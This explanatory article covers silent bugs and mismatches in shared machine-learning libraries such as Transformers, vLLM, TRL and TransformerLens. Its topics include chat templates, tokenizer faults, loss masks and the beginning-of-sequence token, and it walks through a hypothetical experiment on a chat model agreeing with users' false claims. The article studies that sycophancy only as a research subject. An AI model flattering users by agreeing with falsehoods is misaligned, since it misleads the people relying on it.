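# Silent bugs in shared machine-learning libraries and the research results they affect

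## What a silent bug is and which software studies share

A silent bug is an error in a program that gives a wrong result without a crash, an exception or a warning. Transformers, a library maintained by the company Hugging Face, is used in much open research on language models. For years its training code gave some words of the training text more weight than others whenever a researcher chose a common memory-saving setting. Runs finished and their training curves looked normal. Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), a post by a company that makes fine-tuning software, dates the first report to 2021. After another report in October 2024, the repair took less than a day, according to Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024).

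Software engineers distinguish silent bugs from others by what the user sees. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) counts a bug as silent when a model computes or behaves wrongly but the program doesn't crash, hang or print an error message. A crash is less harmful because the program stops, usually reports the line where it stopped, and produces no number that anyone could publish. The paper's opening example comes from a user of Keras, the high-level interface to Google's TensorFlow library, who trained a toy classifier to 100% accuracy, saved it, loaded it straight back and measured 50%, the same accuracy as before training. Loading had changed the weights. The user's script happened to measure accuracy both before saving and after loading. Someone who measured it only after loading would have concluded that the model had learned nothing, and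 might well have looked for the mistake in their own code.

Silent bugs are harder to notice in machine learning than in most software, partly because nobody has the right answer to compare with. A tester can check whether a sorting function returned a sorted list, but a researcher who fine-tunes a new model doesn't know in advance what accuracy it ought to reach. Testers call a method for telling right outputs from wrong ones an oracle. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, sort the silent bugs of libraries such as PyTorch, the numerical library underneath Transformers, into nine types and find that eight of them lack a general oracle. The exception is a wrong gradient, which a tester can check against a numerical estimate. A common automatic test runs the same operation on a CPU and on a GPU and compares the results, which detects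 numerical disagreements but misses a fault that both versions share.

Training also makes up for part of the damage. Karpathy (2019), in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, describes a programmer who mirrors training images left to right but forgets to mirror the labels. The network can still work fairly well because it can learn to detect mirrored images and mirror its answers. In another mistake he has met several times, a wrong array operation mixes the examples in a batch, and the network learns to ignore data from the other examples. Nakajima (2019), in *Distortion and Faults in Machine Learning Software*, ran a controlled comparison on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using a training program that was probably correct and a copy with a deliberate bug. The loss curves nearly coincided, and the accuracy curves were indistinguishable. The difference appeared only when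 Nakajima trained again with each program on distorted digits generated from that program's first model. Accuracy on the ordinary test digits then fell by about 10 percentage points with the sound program and about 40 with the faulty one. This was one tiny network, so the experiment shows that the effect can happen but not how often it happens in large models.

Undetected bugs can produce results that look like valid data. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an error in vLLM, a program for running language models at high speed, that cut the score of Google's Gemma 3 on HellaSwag, a benchmark of common-sense text completion, by nearly 30% without any warning. Developers spent months on wrong explanations before they found the cause, a misuse of sliding-window attention, which restricts a layer to a limited stretch of the preceding text. When asked to total the same food order,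 the model answered $29 through Transformers and $100 through vLLM, with neat step-by-step arithmetic both times. A researcher who used the faulty version to compare Gemma 3 with its rivals would have had an ordinary-looking result to report, that Gemma 3 is poor at common sense.

### One experiment from text to conclusion

Suppose a researcher wants to know why a chat model agrees with users who state something false. She fine-tunes an open model, which means she trains it further on a small set of conversations in which the assistant politely disagrees. She counts how often the fine-tuned model still agrees with false statements. Then she looks inside the original model for whatever causes the agreement.

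Her data are conversations, but a language model works by continuing a sequence of tokens, which are integers that each stand for a word or part of one. To convert a conversation into tokens, the chat template, a small program stored with the tokenizer, first joins the messages into one string and inserts markers that show who is speaking. The tokenizer then splits the string into tokens. Developers choose the markers when they train a model, and their choices differ. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a page of the Transformers documentation, compares Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, two chat models that started from the same base model. Mistral-7B-Instruct encloses each user message in a pair of instruction markers, while Zephyr-7B puts a marker with the speaker's role before every message. Such models still answer when given the wrong markers, but they perform much worse.

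Researchers usually get both components through Transformers. The library long had two tokenizer implementations, "fast" and "slow", but Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* (2025) announces that version 5 onward drops this distinction and uses a single default backend. Anyone rerunning an older experiment may therefore be running different tokenizer code from the original, even with the same model and text.

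Next the tokens enter the model. A published model consists mainly of weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training has fixed, and the weights are useless without code that multiplies and adds them in the right order. Transformers supplies that code as well. What comes out is a list of logits at each position in the text, one score for every token in the model's vocabulary. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the model's probability for that token as the next one is

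$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Computers store weights and logits as floating-point numbers with a fixed number of binary digits, so they round the result of almost every multiplication and addition. The 32-bit format, FP32, rounds finely. To save memory, researchers usually load large models in a 16-bit format, either FP16 or BF16, which covers a wider range than FP16 in coarser steps. The same weights can therefore give slightly different logits on two machines even when nothing is wrong, and a small error from a bug can be mistaken for rounding.

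For the fine-tuning itself she would probably use TRL, Hugging Face's library for training models further after their initial training, which builds on a class in Transformers called the Trainer. Training needs a number that measures how wrong the model is, and for language models that number is the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t} \log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t).$$

Here $x_{t+1}$ is the actual next token and $N$ is the number of tokens that count towards the loss, excluding padding, the filler that brings short texts up to the length of long ones. A token the model gave probability 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the sum, and one it gave probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. The code has to match the logits at each position with the token one place later. If it instead pairs them with the token at the same position, the model receives as input the token it should predict, and the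 loss becomes misleadingly low. Karpathy lists this among the errors that raise no exception.

The software computes the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises or falls as that weight changes. An optimizer then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Large batches of text do not fit in memory, so the trainer often works through several micro-batches and adds up their gradients before it changes any weight. In the example in Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation*, 4 micro-batches of 8 examples give an effective batch size of 32. The error of 2021 to 2024 was in this step. Transformers divided each micro-batch's loss by that micro-batch's token count instead of the total token count $N$, so tokens in micro-batches with little text counted for more.

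The researcher now needs thousands of answers from her new model. Transformers can generate text through its generate function, but most people who need answers in bulk use an inference engine such as vLLM or its competitor SGLang. To run faster, these engines store the attention results for earlier tokens instead of recomputing them, add new requests to a batch while others are still running, and reimplement the model. Gu and colleagues point out that vLLM typically merges three projections in the attention layers into one module, while Transformers keeps them separate. The weights she trained through one piece of code now run through another, and her count of how often the model gives in depends on both doing the same calculation. vLLM can also take a model's definition directly from Transformers, so knowing that a study used vLLM is not enough to tell which code ran.

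The last tool in the chain is TransformerLens, a library that Neel Nanda wrote after leaving the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, because he found the open tools for examining a model's internals so poor. Researchers use it to study activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes while it processes a text. Unlike the model's weights, activations change from one text to the next. Many interpretability studies look at the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token position that every layer reads and adds to, and from which the model computes the logits. Users record or change activations with hooks, which are functions that they attach to chosen points in the model and that run whenever the computation reaches those points.

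She records the original model's residual stream on prompts that contain a false claim and on similar prompts that do not, and takes the average difference. Then she uses a hook to subtract that difference while the model answers new prompts. If the model stops agreeing with false claims, she concludes that she has found the direction in the residual stream responsible for the habit. Her conclusion applies to the model only if the template was right, the loss weighted the tokens as she assumed, the inference engine ran the model she had trained, and the activations TransformerLens returned came from the model she thinks she loaded. The final chart would look the same if one of these conditions failed.

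Every stage of this experiment uses Transformers. It supplies the tokenizer, the template mechanism and the model code, TRL trains on top of it, and the current version of TransformerLens loads its models through it. Even where vLLM runs its own code, it depends on Transformers more loosely. In about half of the cases that Gu and colleagues studied, the developers of vLLM and SGLang tracked down silent errors by comparing their output with another framework's, and Transformers is the usual reference. Hugging Face's *Transformers*, the front page of the library's documentation, fairly describes it as "the pivot across frameworks". In December 2025 Hugging Face counted more than 3 million installations a day, over 400 model architectures and more than 750,000 compatible sets of trained weights. Automated build systems must account for many of those installations, so the first figure overstates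 the number of people using the library, but not how much depends on it.

Interpretability is a smaller field, but its studies depend just as heavily on shared libraries. The TransformerLens project page lists more than 9,000 supported models and well-known work done with the library, including studies of how small networks suddenly learn arithmetic and how to find circuits in a model automatically. An error in a shared library like this can affect many papers at once, and two papers may agree because they share the error.

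### Wrong code, surprising defaults and mismatches

People use the word "bug" for three different situations in this software. The plainest is wrong code, where the program does something its developers never intended. The Keras loading error and the Gemma 3 error are examples. *The Foundation Cracks* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of bugs in Transformers and vLLM, cites another from vLLM's issue tracker, in which the generation function could return incorrect text in certain cases when the maximum length set for the model was not a multiple of the engine's internal block size. Hardly any user would think to check for that, and nobody who knows of the behaviour defends it.

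A surprising default is harder to judge, because the code does what its developers intended but not what a reasonable user expects. For example, the older loader in TransformerLens changes a model's weights by default. It folds LayerNorm, a rescaling step in front of the model's components, into the neighbouring weights, and it centres some weights around zero. These changes make the model easier to interpret and should not affect its predicted probabilities, but they change its activations. The loader recommended in version 3 keeps the Hugging Face weights unchanged. Two researchers can therefore load GPT-2 in the same library, both follow the instructions, and get different activations at the same point in the model.

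The error in the training loss is a borderline case between these two. Unsloth treated it as a bug in the loss calculation. Hugging Face wrote that it was "mostly a default that should be updated by the end-user", since each model's built-in loss function was meant for the standard case and users with other needs were supposed to compute their own. But Hugging Face acknowledged in the same post that the Trainer relied heavily on those built-in functions. Unsloth's description is more useful, because a user who switched on gradient accumulation in the Trainer had no reason to suspect that this counted as a special case.

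A mismatch is an error in how two correct components are combined. For example, many chat templates write the special token that opens a text, and many tokenizers add the same token to any string they receive. A researcher who applies the template and then tokenizes the result separately with default settings gives the model two opening tokens where its training data had one. Hugging Face warns that such duplicates hurt performance, and recommends doing both steps in a single call or stopping the tokenizer from adding special tokens.

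These distinctions affect what studies of silent bugs count. Tambon and colleagues included an issue only if the developers had acknowledged a real bug and eventually fixed it, and they excluded users' mistakes and misunderstandings. Jiang and colleagues collected commits that repaired code. Both methods are sensible for studying libraries, but they leave out most mismatches and many surprising defaults. Gu and colleagues include slightly more, counting wrongly configured chat templates among their causes. The effect matters more than the cause to someone whose published number is off, so a code defect, a mismatch or a surprising default counts as a silent bug when it changes a result and nobody notices. A default that the author knows about and reports is not a silent bug.

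The difference also affects where someone can find the cause. When a developer fixes wrong code, the library's history records the change, so a researcher can look up which versions had the fault. The documentation lists defaults. A mismatch exists only in the script that joined the two components, and since the libraries have nothing to fix, no release note will mention it.

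## Checking the chat template and the tokenizer

The researcher who is fine-tuning her model to disagree politely has to check her own token sequences for mismatches between the template and the tokenizer. In the documentation for TRL, the training library she uses, Hugging Face writes, "In most cases you don't need to worry about chat templates", because models ship with a template and TRL applies it. This is fair advice for building a working chatbot, but researchers should know exactly what the template produced before they publish a number.

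### From messages to tokens

The TRL documentation shows the chat template of Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, a small chat model from Alibaba. The template is written in Jinja, a language for filling in blanks in text. For each message, it writes an opening marker, the speaker's role, a newline, the message, a closing marker and another newline.

Suppose the conversation has two messages, "Hi!" from the user and "Hello." from the assistant. The template checks whether the first message has the role "system", which is for standing instructions to the model. It doesn't, so the template inserts the system message "You are a helpful assistant." before "Hi!", and the finished string contains three messages.

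The tokenizer encodes each marker as a single integer. The inserted system message takes 11 tokens: the opening marker, the role name, a newline, six for the sentence and its full stop, the closing marker and a final newline. The other two messages take 7 tokens each. The model therefore receives 25 tokens, of which the researcher typed four ("Hi", "!", "Hello" and "."). To get an answer from the model, she leaves out the reply and switches on the generation prompt, which ends the input with an opening marker, the role name "assistant" and a newline.

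Some software converts a chat request directly to token IDs without first formatting it as a string. Mistral AI's *Demystifying Mistral's Instruct Tokenization & Chat Templates* explains that the company's mistral-common package works this way. Moonshot AI made a similar choice for its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a Python program builds the model's token sequence, with no Jinja template. This removes one place where a stray space can get in, but vLLM had to write its own version of the program, and the two versions must agree.

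### Failures and their symptoms

Raschka's guide to prompt templates for fine-tuning lists the usual symptoms of using a template from the wrong model family: the model repeats the user's words, writes both sides of the conversation, prints role markers in its answer or ignores the system message. On easy requests there may be no symptoms. A quick check is to count the tokens in each marker. A marker from another family is normally missing from the vocabulary, so the tokenizer splits it into several ordinary tokens of punctuation and letters.

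Templates within a model family can differ by a single space, which counting won't reveal. Mistral AI's *Tokenization* lists templates for versions 1 and 3 that use the same markers with different whitespace around them. The base model Mixtral-8x22B belongs to version 1 and its instruction-tuned counterpart to version 3. To detect such differences, a researcher needs the developer's own tokenizer for comparison. *Align tokenizer with mistral-common*, a proposed fix to the tokenizer of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, includes a script that runs the same six-message conversation through mistral-common and Transformers. Older runs have another risk, because Transformers used to supply a default template to any model that had none. A study from that period may therefore have used a template that neither the model's developer nor the researchers chose. Hugging Face dropped the practice after it "led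 to various issues", according to a reply in the forum thread *Chat_template is not set & throwing error*.

If the generation prompt is missing, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. The prompt can be missing even when the user requests it, as happened with Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to match Moonshot's own service on a benchmark of 4,000 requests, many of which should lead the model to call a tool (an outside program). Moonshot's service produced 1,286 valid tool calls and vLLM produced 218. The tokenizer's template function accepted the generation-prompt setting only through a catch-all for extra arguments. For security reasons, vLLM passed on only arguments that the function named explicitly, so it dropped the setting without warning.

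The post's author found the cause by rendering the prompt separately and sending the finished string to a lower-level vLLM interface, which made most of the failures disappear. A second fault, found later, was that vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and the template printed the list's programming notation into the prompt. After these faults and a third, in the handling of tool-call names, were fixed, the count rose to 971 according to the post's text, or 1,007 according to its table. The post doesn't give a separate figure for the generation prompt fault, but the manual test suggests that it caused most of the failures.

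Adding a generation prompt where a reply already exists is also a mistake. Hugging Face advises turning the setting off for training data, since a finished conversation needs no opening for another reply. Its text-generation pipeline sets this automatically, and if the last message comes from the assistant, the pipeline continues it as the start of a reply. In both cases, decoding the last few tokens of the prompt shows whose turn is open. Some models, including some from the Llama family, have no marker before the assistant's reply, so the setting does nothing for them.

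A model learns during training where to end a reply from the end-of-turn token. If the training text lacks this token, or the loss ignores it, the model may continue past its answer and write the user's next message too. Our researcher would then be scoring text in which the model wrote both sides of the conversation. She can catch this by checking that the end-of-turn token in each training reply counts towards the loss, and by reading a few raw outputs before any clean-up code removes the excess.

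When a chat template adds a default system prompt, it is unclear what a paper means by "no system prompt". If the system message is left out, Qwen2's template inserts "You are a helpful assistant." An empty system message prevents this, but the model still receives the markers of a system message with nothing between them. Removing the markers as well requires altering the template. The default can also change while the model's name stays the same. Moonshot AI's changelog for Kimi K2 lists a fix to the template for multi-turn tool calls on 15 July 2025 and a new default system prompt three days later, so two groups that tested Kimi K2 that week may have sent it different instructions.

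A chat template's default settings can change how a model behaves. According to scchow's *Fixed jinja chat templates for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 & 3.8 (v22.3)*, the official Qwen 3.8 template sets the reasoning effort to its highest level unless the user changes it, and the model often uses up its token budget before it answers. The page offers a competing template, so its claims about the official one need independent confirmation. The default setting is easy to check by rendering a conversation without any options and looking for text about reasoning. A template can also lose a system message. njbrake, a Hugging Face forum user, found that a Llama template returned an empty string for a conversation that contained only a system message, and Hugging Face staff reproduced the problem.

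Some chat templates add the current date to the prompt. The template for gpt-oss, a family of open models from OpenAI, adds the date and a knowledge cutoff and moves the developer's "system" message into a separate "developer" role, according to a post in the newsletter Asimov's Addendum. Meta's template for Llama 3.2 takes the date from the computer's clock unless the user supplies one. An unchanged script can therefore send different tokens on different days. This matters most for questions about time, but it also breaks any test that expects runs on different days to agree exactly. Passing a fixed date prevents the problem, and saving the rendered prompts with the results lets others detect it.

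### Where the answer begins

When a model is trained on conversations, the loss should usually cover only the assistant's words. The loss mask, a list with one entry per token, decides which tokens count. Raschka points out that a correct template can come with a wrong mask, because the two are separate. In the example of "Hi!" and "Hello.", the mask should select three of the 25 tokens: "Hello", the full stop and the closing marker. Some training templates also include the newline that follows. If the mask starts three tokens early, it includes the opening marker, the role name and the newline, and the model is trained to write a header that the software will insert anyway. If it starts one token late, the model isn't trained to produce "Hello", and a one-word answer such as "Yes" would be left out entirely.

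TRL can build the mask automatically, but only if the template marks where the assistant's output begins and ends. Most shipped templates don't, so when the user asks for a loss on assistant tokens only, TRL swaps in a patched template for supported models. The patched template for Google's Gemma leaves the assistant header unmarked because the model never generates it. The one for Liquid AI's LFM2 includes the closing marker in the marked text, since the model must learn to stop there.

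The swap can also change the text. Qwen3 writes a block of reasoning before its answer. Its original template leaves that block out of some assistant messages, depending on their position in the conversation. TRL's patched version always includes the block, so that adding the result of a tool call doesn't alter the earlier messages. Training conversations may therefore have a reasoning block in every reply, while test conversations lack some of them. Whether this matters depends on the task, but a researcher can see the difference by rendering one long conversation with both templates.

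People who write their own masks often tokenize the prompt separately, count its tokens and exclude that many tokens of the full text from the loss. This can mask part or all of the answer, because the prompt may take up fewer tokens in the full text than on its own. Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5* shows that SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, splits "Hello world" into two tokens, "Hello" and " world", with the space in the second. Suppose the prompt is "Hello " with a space at the end and the answer is "world". The prompt alone has two tokens, "Hello" and a bare space, so the code masks the first two tokens of the full text. These include the entire answer, so the example contributes nothing to training. If the answer is "world peace", the mask removes "world" and leaves "peace".

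Tokenizing both parts separately and joining the integers avoids the wrong count, but it gives the model three tokens, "Hello", a bare space and "world". At test time the model is more likely to receive the usual two, "Hello" and " world". Chat markers reduce this risk because tokenizers do not merge ordinary text across them. The risk remains in Qwen2's format because the assistant header ends in an ordinary newline. If the reply begins with another newline, the tokenizer can merge the two into one token that straddles the boundary. It is safer to tokenize the complete text once, use the tokenizer's record of which characters each token covers, and set the mask from those positions.

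### How far results move

The best-known comparison favours using a model's own template. Towards Data Science's *Evaluations with Chat Formats* (2024) tested seven open chat models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as writing 450 to 500 words or answering in a fixed data format. Each model ran once with its template and once without, and its score was the average of four accuracy measures. All seven models scored higher with the template, and Zephyr-7B gained the most, 39% according to the article. For Llama 2, Asimov's Addendum gives 53.1% with the template and 46.29% without, apparently from the same table. The article's 95% confidence intervals extend 2.75 to 4.25 points either side of a score, so Llama 2's 6.81-point gain is larger than the uncertainty in one score, but not by a wide margin. IFEval consists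 of chat requests, which suit chat formatting, and according to the article, the result probably won't hold for every benchmark.

*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) found that the native chat template lowered accuracy on all six models it tested, usually substantially, and ran its main experiments without one. Earlier code for similar experiments had applied templates to three of its four models, and those three also did better without templates on the new paper's test questions. The way some benchmarks score answers probably contributes to this. For MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, the paper runs the model once and picks the answer letter with the highest logit. A chat template prepares a model to begin a conversational reply, whose first token may not be an answer letter.

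Using or omitting the chat template can reverse a conclusion. *The Powerless Noise* (2026) re-examines a published claim that adding irrelevant documents to a question makes a model's answers more accurate. Without a chat template, one model's score rose from 14.62% with no documents to 67.93% with 14, which strongly supports the claim. With the template, its score fell from 67.53% to 35.15%.

The limit on answer length partly explains this. With its template, Llama 2 tended to start a formatted reply and run out of tokens before it reached the answer. These cut-off replies made up 53.6% of its errors with no documents and 68.8% with 14. When Llama 3 had both its template and a higher limit, it scored 77.74% and 80.77%, so the documents made little difference. Someone who tested only the template would have blamed it for errors that the token limit caused.

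Using the chat template may change how far apart two models score without changing which one ranks higher. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) measured how closely Qwen2.5 models agree with a reference ordering, and by what margin. Two of the instruction-tuned models showed much larger margins with the chat template than with plain prompts, but at every model size the instruction-tuned model still came out ahead of its base model. This was a side check with no estimate of sampling error. It supports claims about which model is better aligned with the reference, but gives little support to claims about how much better.

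Fine-tuning a chat model without its template can damage the model. *The Future of Facts* (2026) trained chat models on new factual sentences, and its first attempt, which used no template, strongly degraded their ability to follow instructions. The final version wrapped every training sentence as a user message and never used the assistant's turn. A more conventional format, with a question from the user and the sentence as the assistant's reply, did not give strong results either. Someone who saw only the first attempt could have mistaken a general loss of ability for something specific to how models learn facts.

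In the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used open package from the research group EleutherAI, users must switch on the chat template. The documentation explains that doing so also removes the space the package normally puts before the answer and turns worked examples into a conversation with several turns, so a comparison of runs with and without the setting changes three things. juliafalcao (2024), in *Chat template not being used despite passing --apply_chat_template option*, reported results files in which the template field was empty although the command had requested a template. The report doesn't establish whether the template was missing from the runs or only from the record, but the saved prompts would show which.

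### Safety measurements

Another reason templates affect refusal rates is that the system message often contains safety instructions. Chat models can become less safe when fine-tuned on harmless data, a known problem that Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) studied in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat, Mistral 7B Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on mathematics problems, medical conversations and general instructions, and varied the prompt template in training and at test time. They recommend training without a safety prompt and adding one at test time, which significantly reduced the rise in unsafe behaviour.

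This runs against the usual advice to use one format throughout. "The refusal rate after fine-tuning" is also an incomplete description, because a safety prompt can be present or absent both in training and at test time, which gives four arrangements. A single reported refusal rate covers only one of them. Two groups could fine-tune the same model on the same data, make no mistakes, and still disagree about whether the training made it unsafe. The models in this experiment are old, so the size of the effect may have changed, but researchers still need to report which arrangement they used.

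Chat templates also affect what models write about themselves, which matters for safety tests that ask a model about its own nature or wishes. *As a Language Model* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned models with and without the template. It reports that the template changes the voice a model uses to refer to itself, and that shifting the model's activations along one direction produces the same change.

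That finding also matters for interpretability. If our researcher used the template only for her prompts with a false claim, the direction she finds would partly represent the template. Steering with it might well change how the model talks, and she could mistake that for a change in its tendency to agree. Before she reports a refusal or agreement rate, she should run the same requests with the native template, with the default system message removed, and with any safety prompt the deployed model would have. If the rate varies a lot across these runs, she should report the range in the paper.

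### The Mistral tokenizer error

The tokenizer itself can also be wrong, as a widely distributed one was in 2025. Most tokenizers cut text into pieces with a regular expression, a pattern that describes which characters belong together, before merging characters into tokens only within each piece. Mistral AI's *Fixing Mistral-Common vs Hugging Face Tokenizer Mismatch* announced that the Hugging Face tokenizer file for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B-Instruct-2503 contained the wrong pattern.

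The company's example is the word "The" in single quotation marks. The correct tokenizer separates the quotation marks from the word and keeps "The" whole, but the faulty one also splits "The" into "T" and "he". Its pattern begins with a case-insensitive rule for English contractions such as "don't" and "we'd". The rule treats the opening quotation mark and the "T" as the end of a contraction and cuts the word after them. It would also cut the name O'Donnell after the "D".

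Mistral AI noticed a discrepancy in fewer than 1% of tokens. That sounds harmless, but a prompt contains many tokens. If a share $q$ of tokens is wrong and errors fall independently, the chance that a prompt of $n$ tokens contains at least one is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

With $q = 0.005$ and $n = 300$, about 78% of prompts would have at least one error. Real errors cluster in certain kinds of text, so fewer prompts would have an error, and some would have many.

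The two patterns also suggest that the share depends on the language. The correct pattern treats combining marks, which represent most vowels in Hindi and several other languages, as parts of words. The faulty one does not, so it can split a Hindi word before a vowel sign. The bug could have affected a Hindi benchmark far more than the 1% figure suggests, though Mistral AI's post gives no breakdown by language.

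The "2503" in the model's name stands for March 2025. Hugging Face's *Releases* lists a fix for "some Mistral tokenizers" in version 4.57.2 of Transformers, on 24 November. If the faulty file dates from the model's release, the error lasted about eight months. Hugging Face published version 4.57.3 the next day because of an unrelated bug in loading models from local files, and said it would withdraw 4.57.2. The notes for *Release v5.6.0*, from April 2026, still list a correction to the code that patches the Mistral pattern.

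Users found it hard to tell which models the error affected. Transformers began to print a warning telling them to set the fix_mistral_regex option when loading the tokenizer, and one person complained of seeing it thousands of times while loading an unrelated Llama 3 tokenizer. Others asked whether the Qwen3 models had been trained with the faulty pattern. Mistral AI answered only for its own model, saying that anyone who had fine-tuned Mistral Small 3.1 with the Hugging Face tokenizer before the repair had used a broken one. It expected fine-tuning to reduce the effect, though training might have been slower and the results somewhat worse. These fine-tuned models have no clean fix, because their original training used the correct tokenization and their fine-tuning used the faulty one.

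Some of Mistral's pages had carried warnings about this kind of problem. On one model page, pandora-s added a notice recommending mistral-common because the company's team had not tested the Transformers tokenizer, which might give incorrect results. Most people who load a model with a single line of code probably didn't read it. A researcher with results from the affected period can tokenize her saved prompts with both patterns and rerun any that differ. If none do, the error didn't affect her inputs.

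### Reading the exact tokens

The basic check for all of these faults is to decode the token IDs that the model received and read the text. The IDs must come from the actual run, because rendering the conversation again in a notebook may produce a different prompt. In the Kimi K2 case, rendering it again would have produced a correct prompt while vLLM was sending a truncated one. The vLLM post calls token IDs the "ultimate ground truth" for subtle problems and notes that its interface can return them.

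Raschka suggests printing the text with whitespace, including newlines, made visible, and then printing the individual tokens around each change of speaker. Printing the first tokens also shows whether the beginning-of-sequence token is missing or duplicated. For training data, researchers should print the loss mask beside the tokens. About ten examples are enough if they include a long conversation, a conversation without a system message and, if the study uses tools, a tool call. The template and the tokenizer can change after a model's release, so researchers should record the version of each along with the weights.

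Decoded text can also hide a difference between two token sequences. Transformers used to delete spaces before punctuation when decoding, a step left over from an older kind of model. In the tokenizers that most current language models use, those spaces are part of the tokens. A 2026 fix skips the step for these tokenizers and prints a warning. Users of older versions can avoid the problem by setting `clean_up_tokenization_spaces=False` or by comparing the token IDs directly.

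## Checking the beginning-of-sequence token

The first token of a printed prompt needs a closer look than the rest. Many developers train their models on text that starts with a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. The token has no meaning of its own, but omitting it from a prompt can ruin a model's predictions, and including it can distort averages of the model's activations.

### Why the first position is unusual

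Attention heads are the parts of a language model that carry information from one token to another. At position $j$, a head gives a weight $a_{j,i}$ to each token $i$ up to and including $j$, and its output is a weighted sum:

$$z_j = \sum_{i \le j} a_{j,i}\, W v_i, \qquad \sum_{i \le j} a_{j,i} = 1.$$

Here $v_i$ is the activation at position $i$ and $W$ is a matrix of trained weights. Because the $a_{j,i}$ must add up to 1, a head can't switch off, but it can make its output almost zero by giving nearly all its weight to a token whose vector $W v_i$ is short. This is usually the first token, and researchers call it an attention sink.

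*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head of this kind in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise it attends to the BOS token. In the paper's example sentence, the apostrophe has the longest vector and the BOS token the shortest, so the head has a large effect after an apostrophe and very little elsewhere.

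Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they limit mixing. Every attention layer blends information from different tokens, and over many layers and long texts the tokens could become hard to tell apart. To test this, they changed one word of a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how much the activations changed at each layer and position. The change had a much larger effect without the BOS token. A researcher who forgot the token would therefore overestimate how sensitive Gemma is to rewording.

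Sinks are stronger in larger models. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 46% of heads give the first token more than 80% of their weight on average. The share is 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B. Barbero and colleagues also trained small models on texts of different lengths. Models trained on 128 tokens at a time developed almost no sinks, while those trained on 2,048 developed many. A toy model trained on short texts is therefore a poor choice for testing whether a script handles the BOS token correctly.

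The activations at the first position can also be very large. In GPT-2 small, one of the 768 numbers in the residual stream reaches about 3,000 there, roughly a hundred times the usual size at later positions. Earlier work that Barbero and colleagues cite traces attention sinks to these massive activations. The activations don't dominate the heads' output, because a normalization step rescales each one before it reaches the heads.

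The first token can attend only to itself. If it is always the BOS token, its activation at a given layer is the same in every prompt, so it contains no information about the text that follows, even though it may be the largest activation in the data.

### Removing the token

To measure how much a missing BOS token hurts a model, Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on 30 billion tokens each. As is usual in pretraining, they joined documents end to end and cut the result into pieces, here of 2,048 tokens. Some models were trained with only a separator at the end of each document. For others, every piece began with a BOS token. In a third group, every document began with a BOS token, even in the middle of a piece, and tokens could not attend to earlier documents.

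They then tested each model on 100 held-out sequences of 512 to 2,048 tokens, with and without a special token in front. The table gives the loss and the share of heads with a sink. A head counts as having a sink if the first token receives more than 30% of its attention weight on average.

| BOS token in training | What the test input starts with | Heads with a sink | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Separator | 65.10% | 2.69 |
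| None | Ordinary text | 65.15% | 2.70 |
| At the start of every piece | BOS token | 90.84% | 2.69 |
| At the start of every piece | Ordinary text | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| Before every document | BOS token | 83.33% | 2.67 |
| Before every document | Ordinary text | 50.24% | 2.68 |

A loss of 2.69 means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 15, and a loss of 7.56 means about 1 in 1,900. The model that always had a BOS token at the start became useless without it. Because the loss is an average over hundreds of tokens, the damage must have extended beyond the opening words. The model's attention sinks also vanished, which suggests it had learned to form them from the BOS token alone.

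The model that had a BOS token before every document lost almost nothing, probably because many of its training pieces started in the middle of a document, so it had also seen text with no BOS token in front. Whether a model needs the token at test time seems to depend on whether it ever trained on text without one at the start, and the tokenizer's settings don't show this. The models were very small, and the paper gives one value for each arrangement, so the size of the jump may not carry over to Llama or Gemma.

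### What a researcher sees in each case

When a model trained with a BOS token receives one, the loss is normal and most attention heads attend mainly to the first position. The predictions are sound, and only averages over the activations need care.

When a model trained with the token doesn't receive it, the symptoms range from obvious to almost invisible. The tokenizer for Meta's Llama 3 did not add the token to plain text until pcuenq's *Update post-processor to add bos* changed the step that inserts special tokens. One user who tested the change reported that it fixed fine-tuning of the base model, which had previously produced a high loss and an infinite gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient). The same user had turned on `add_bos_token` in Axolotl, a popular fine-tuning program, and found that this did not add the token.

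An infinite gradient makes people look for a cause, but an evaluation without the token may produce only a lower score, which people can mistake for a limitation of the model. The fault has also recurred. dzhulgakov, in *Tokenizer needs to be fixed for BOS handling*, reported it again for a Llama 3.2 tokenizer. ZhaofengWu, in *Missing BOS token in tokenized text*, found it in the chat template of a fine-tuned Llama 3 model from the RLHFlow group, although the template for Meta's own Llama 3 Instruct adds the token. It isn't obvious whether to add the token when running such a model. If the group fine-tuned with this template, leaving out the token matches the fine-tuning, while adding it matches Meta's original training. Running the evaluation both ways shows whether the choice affects the score.

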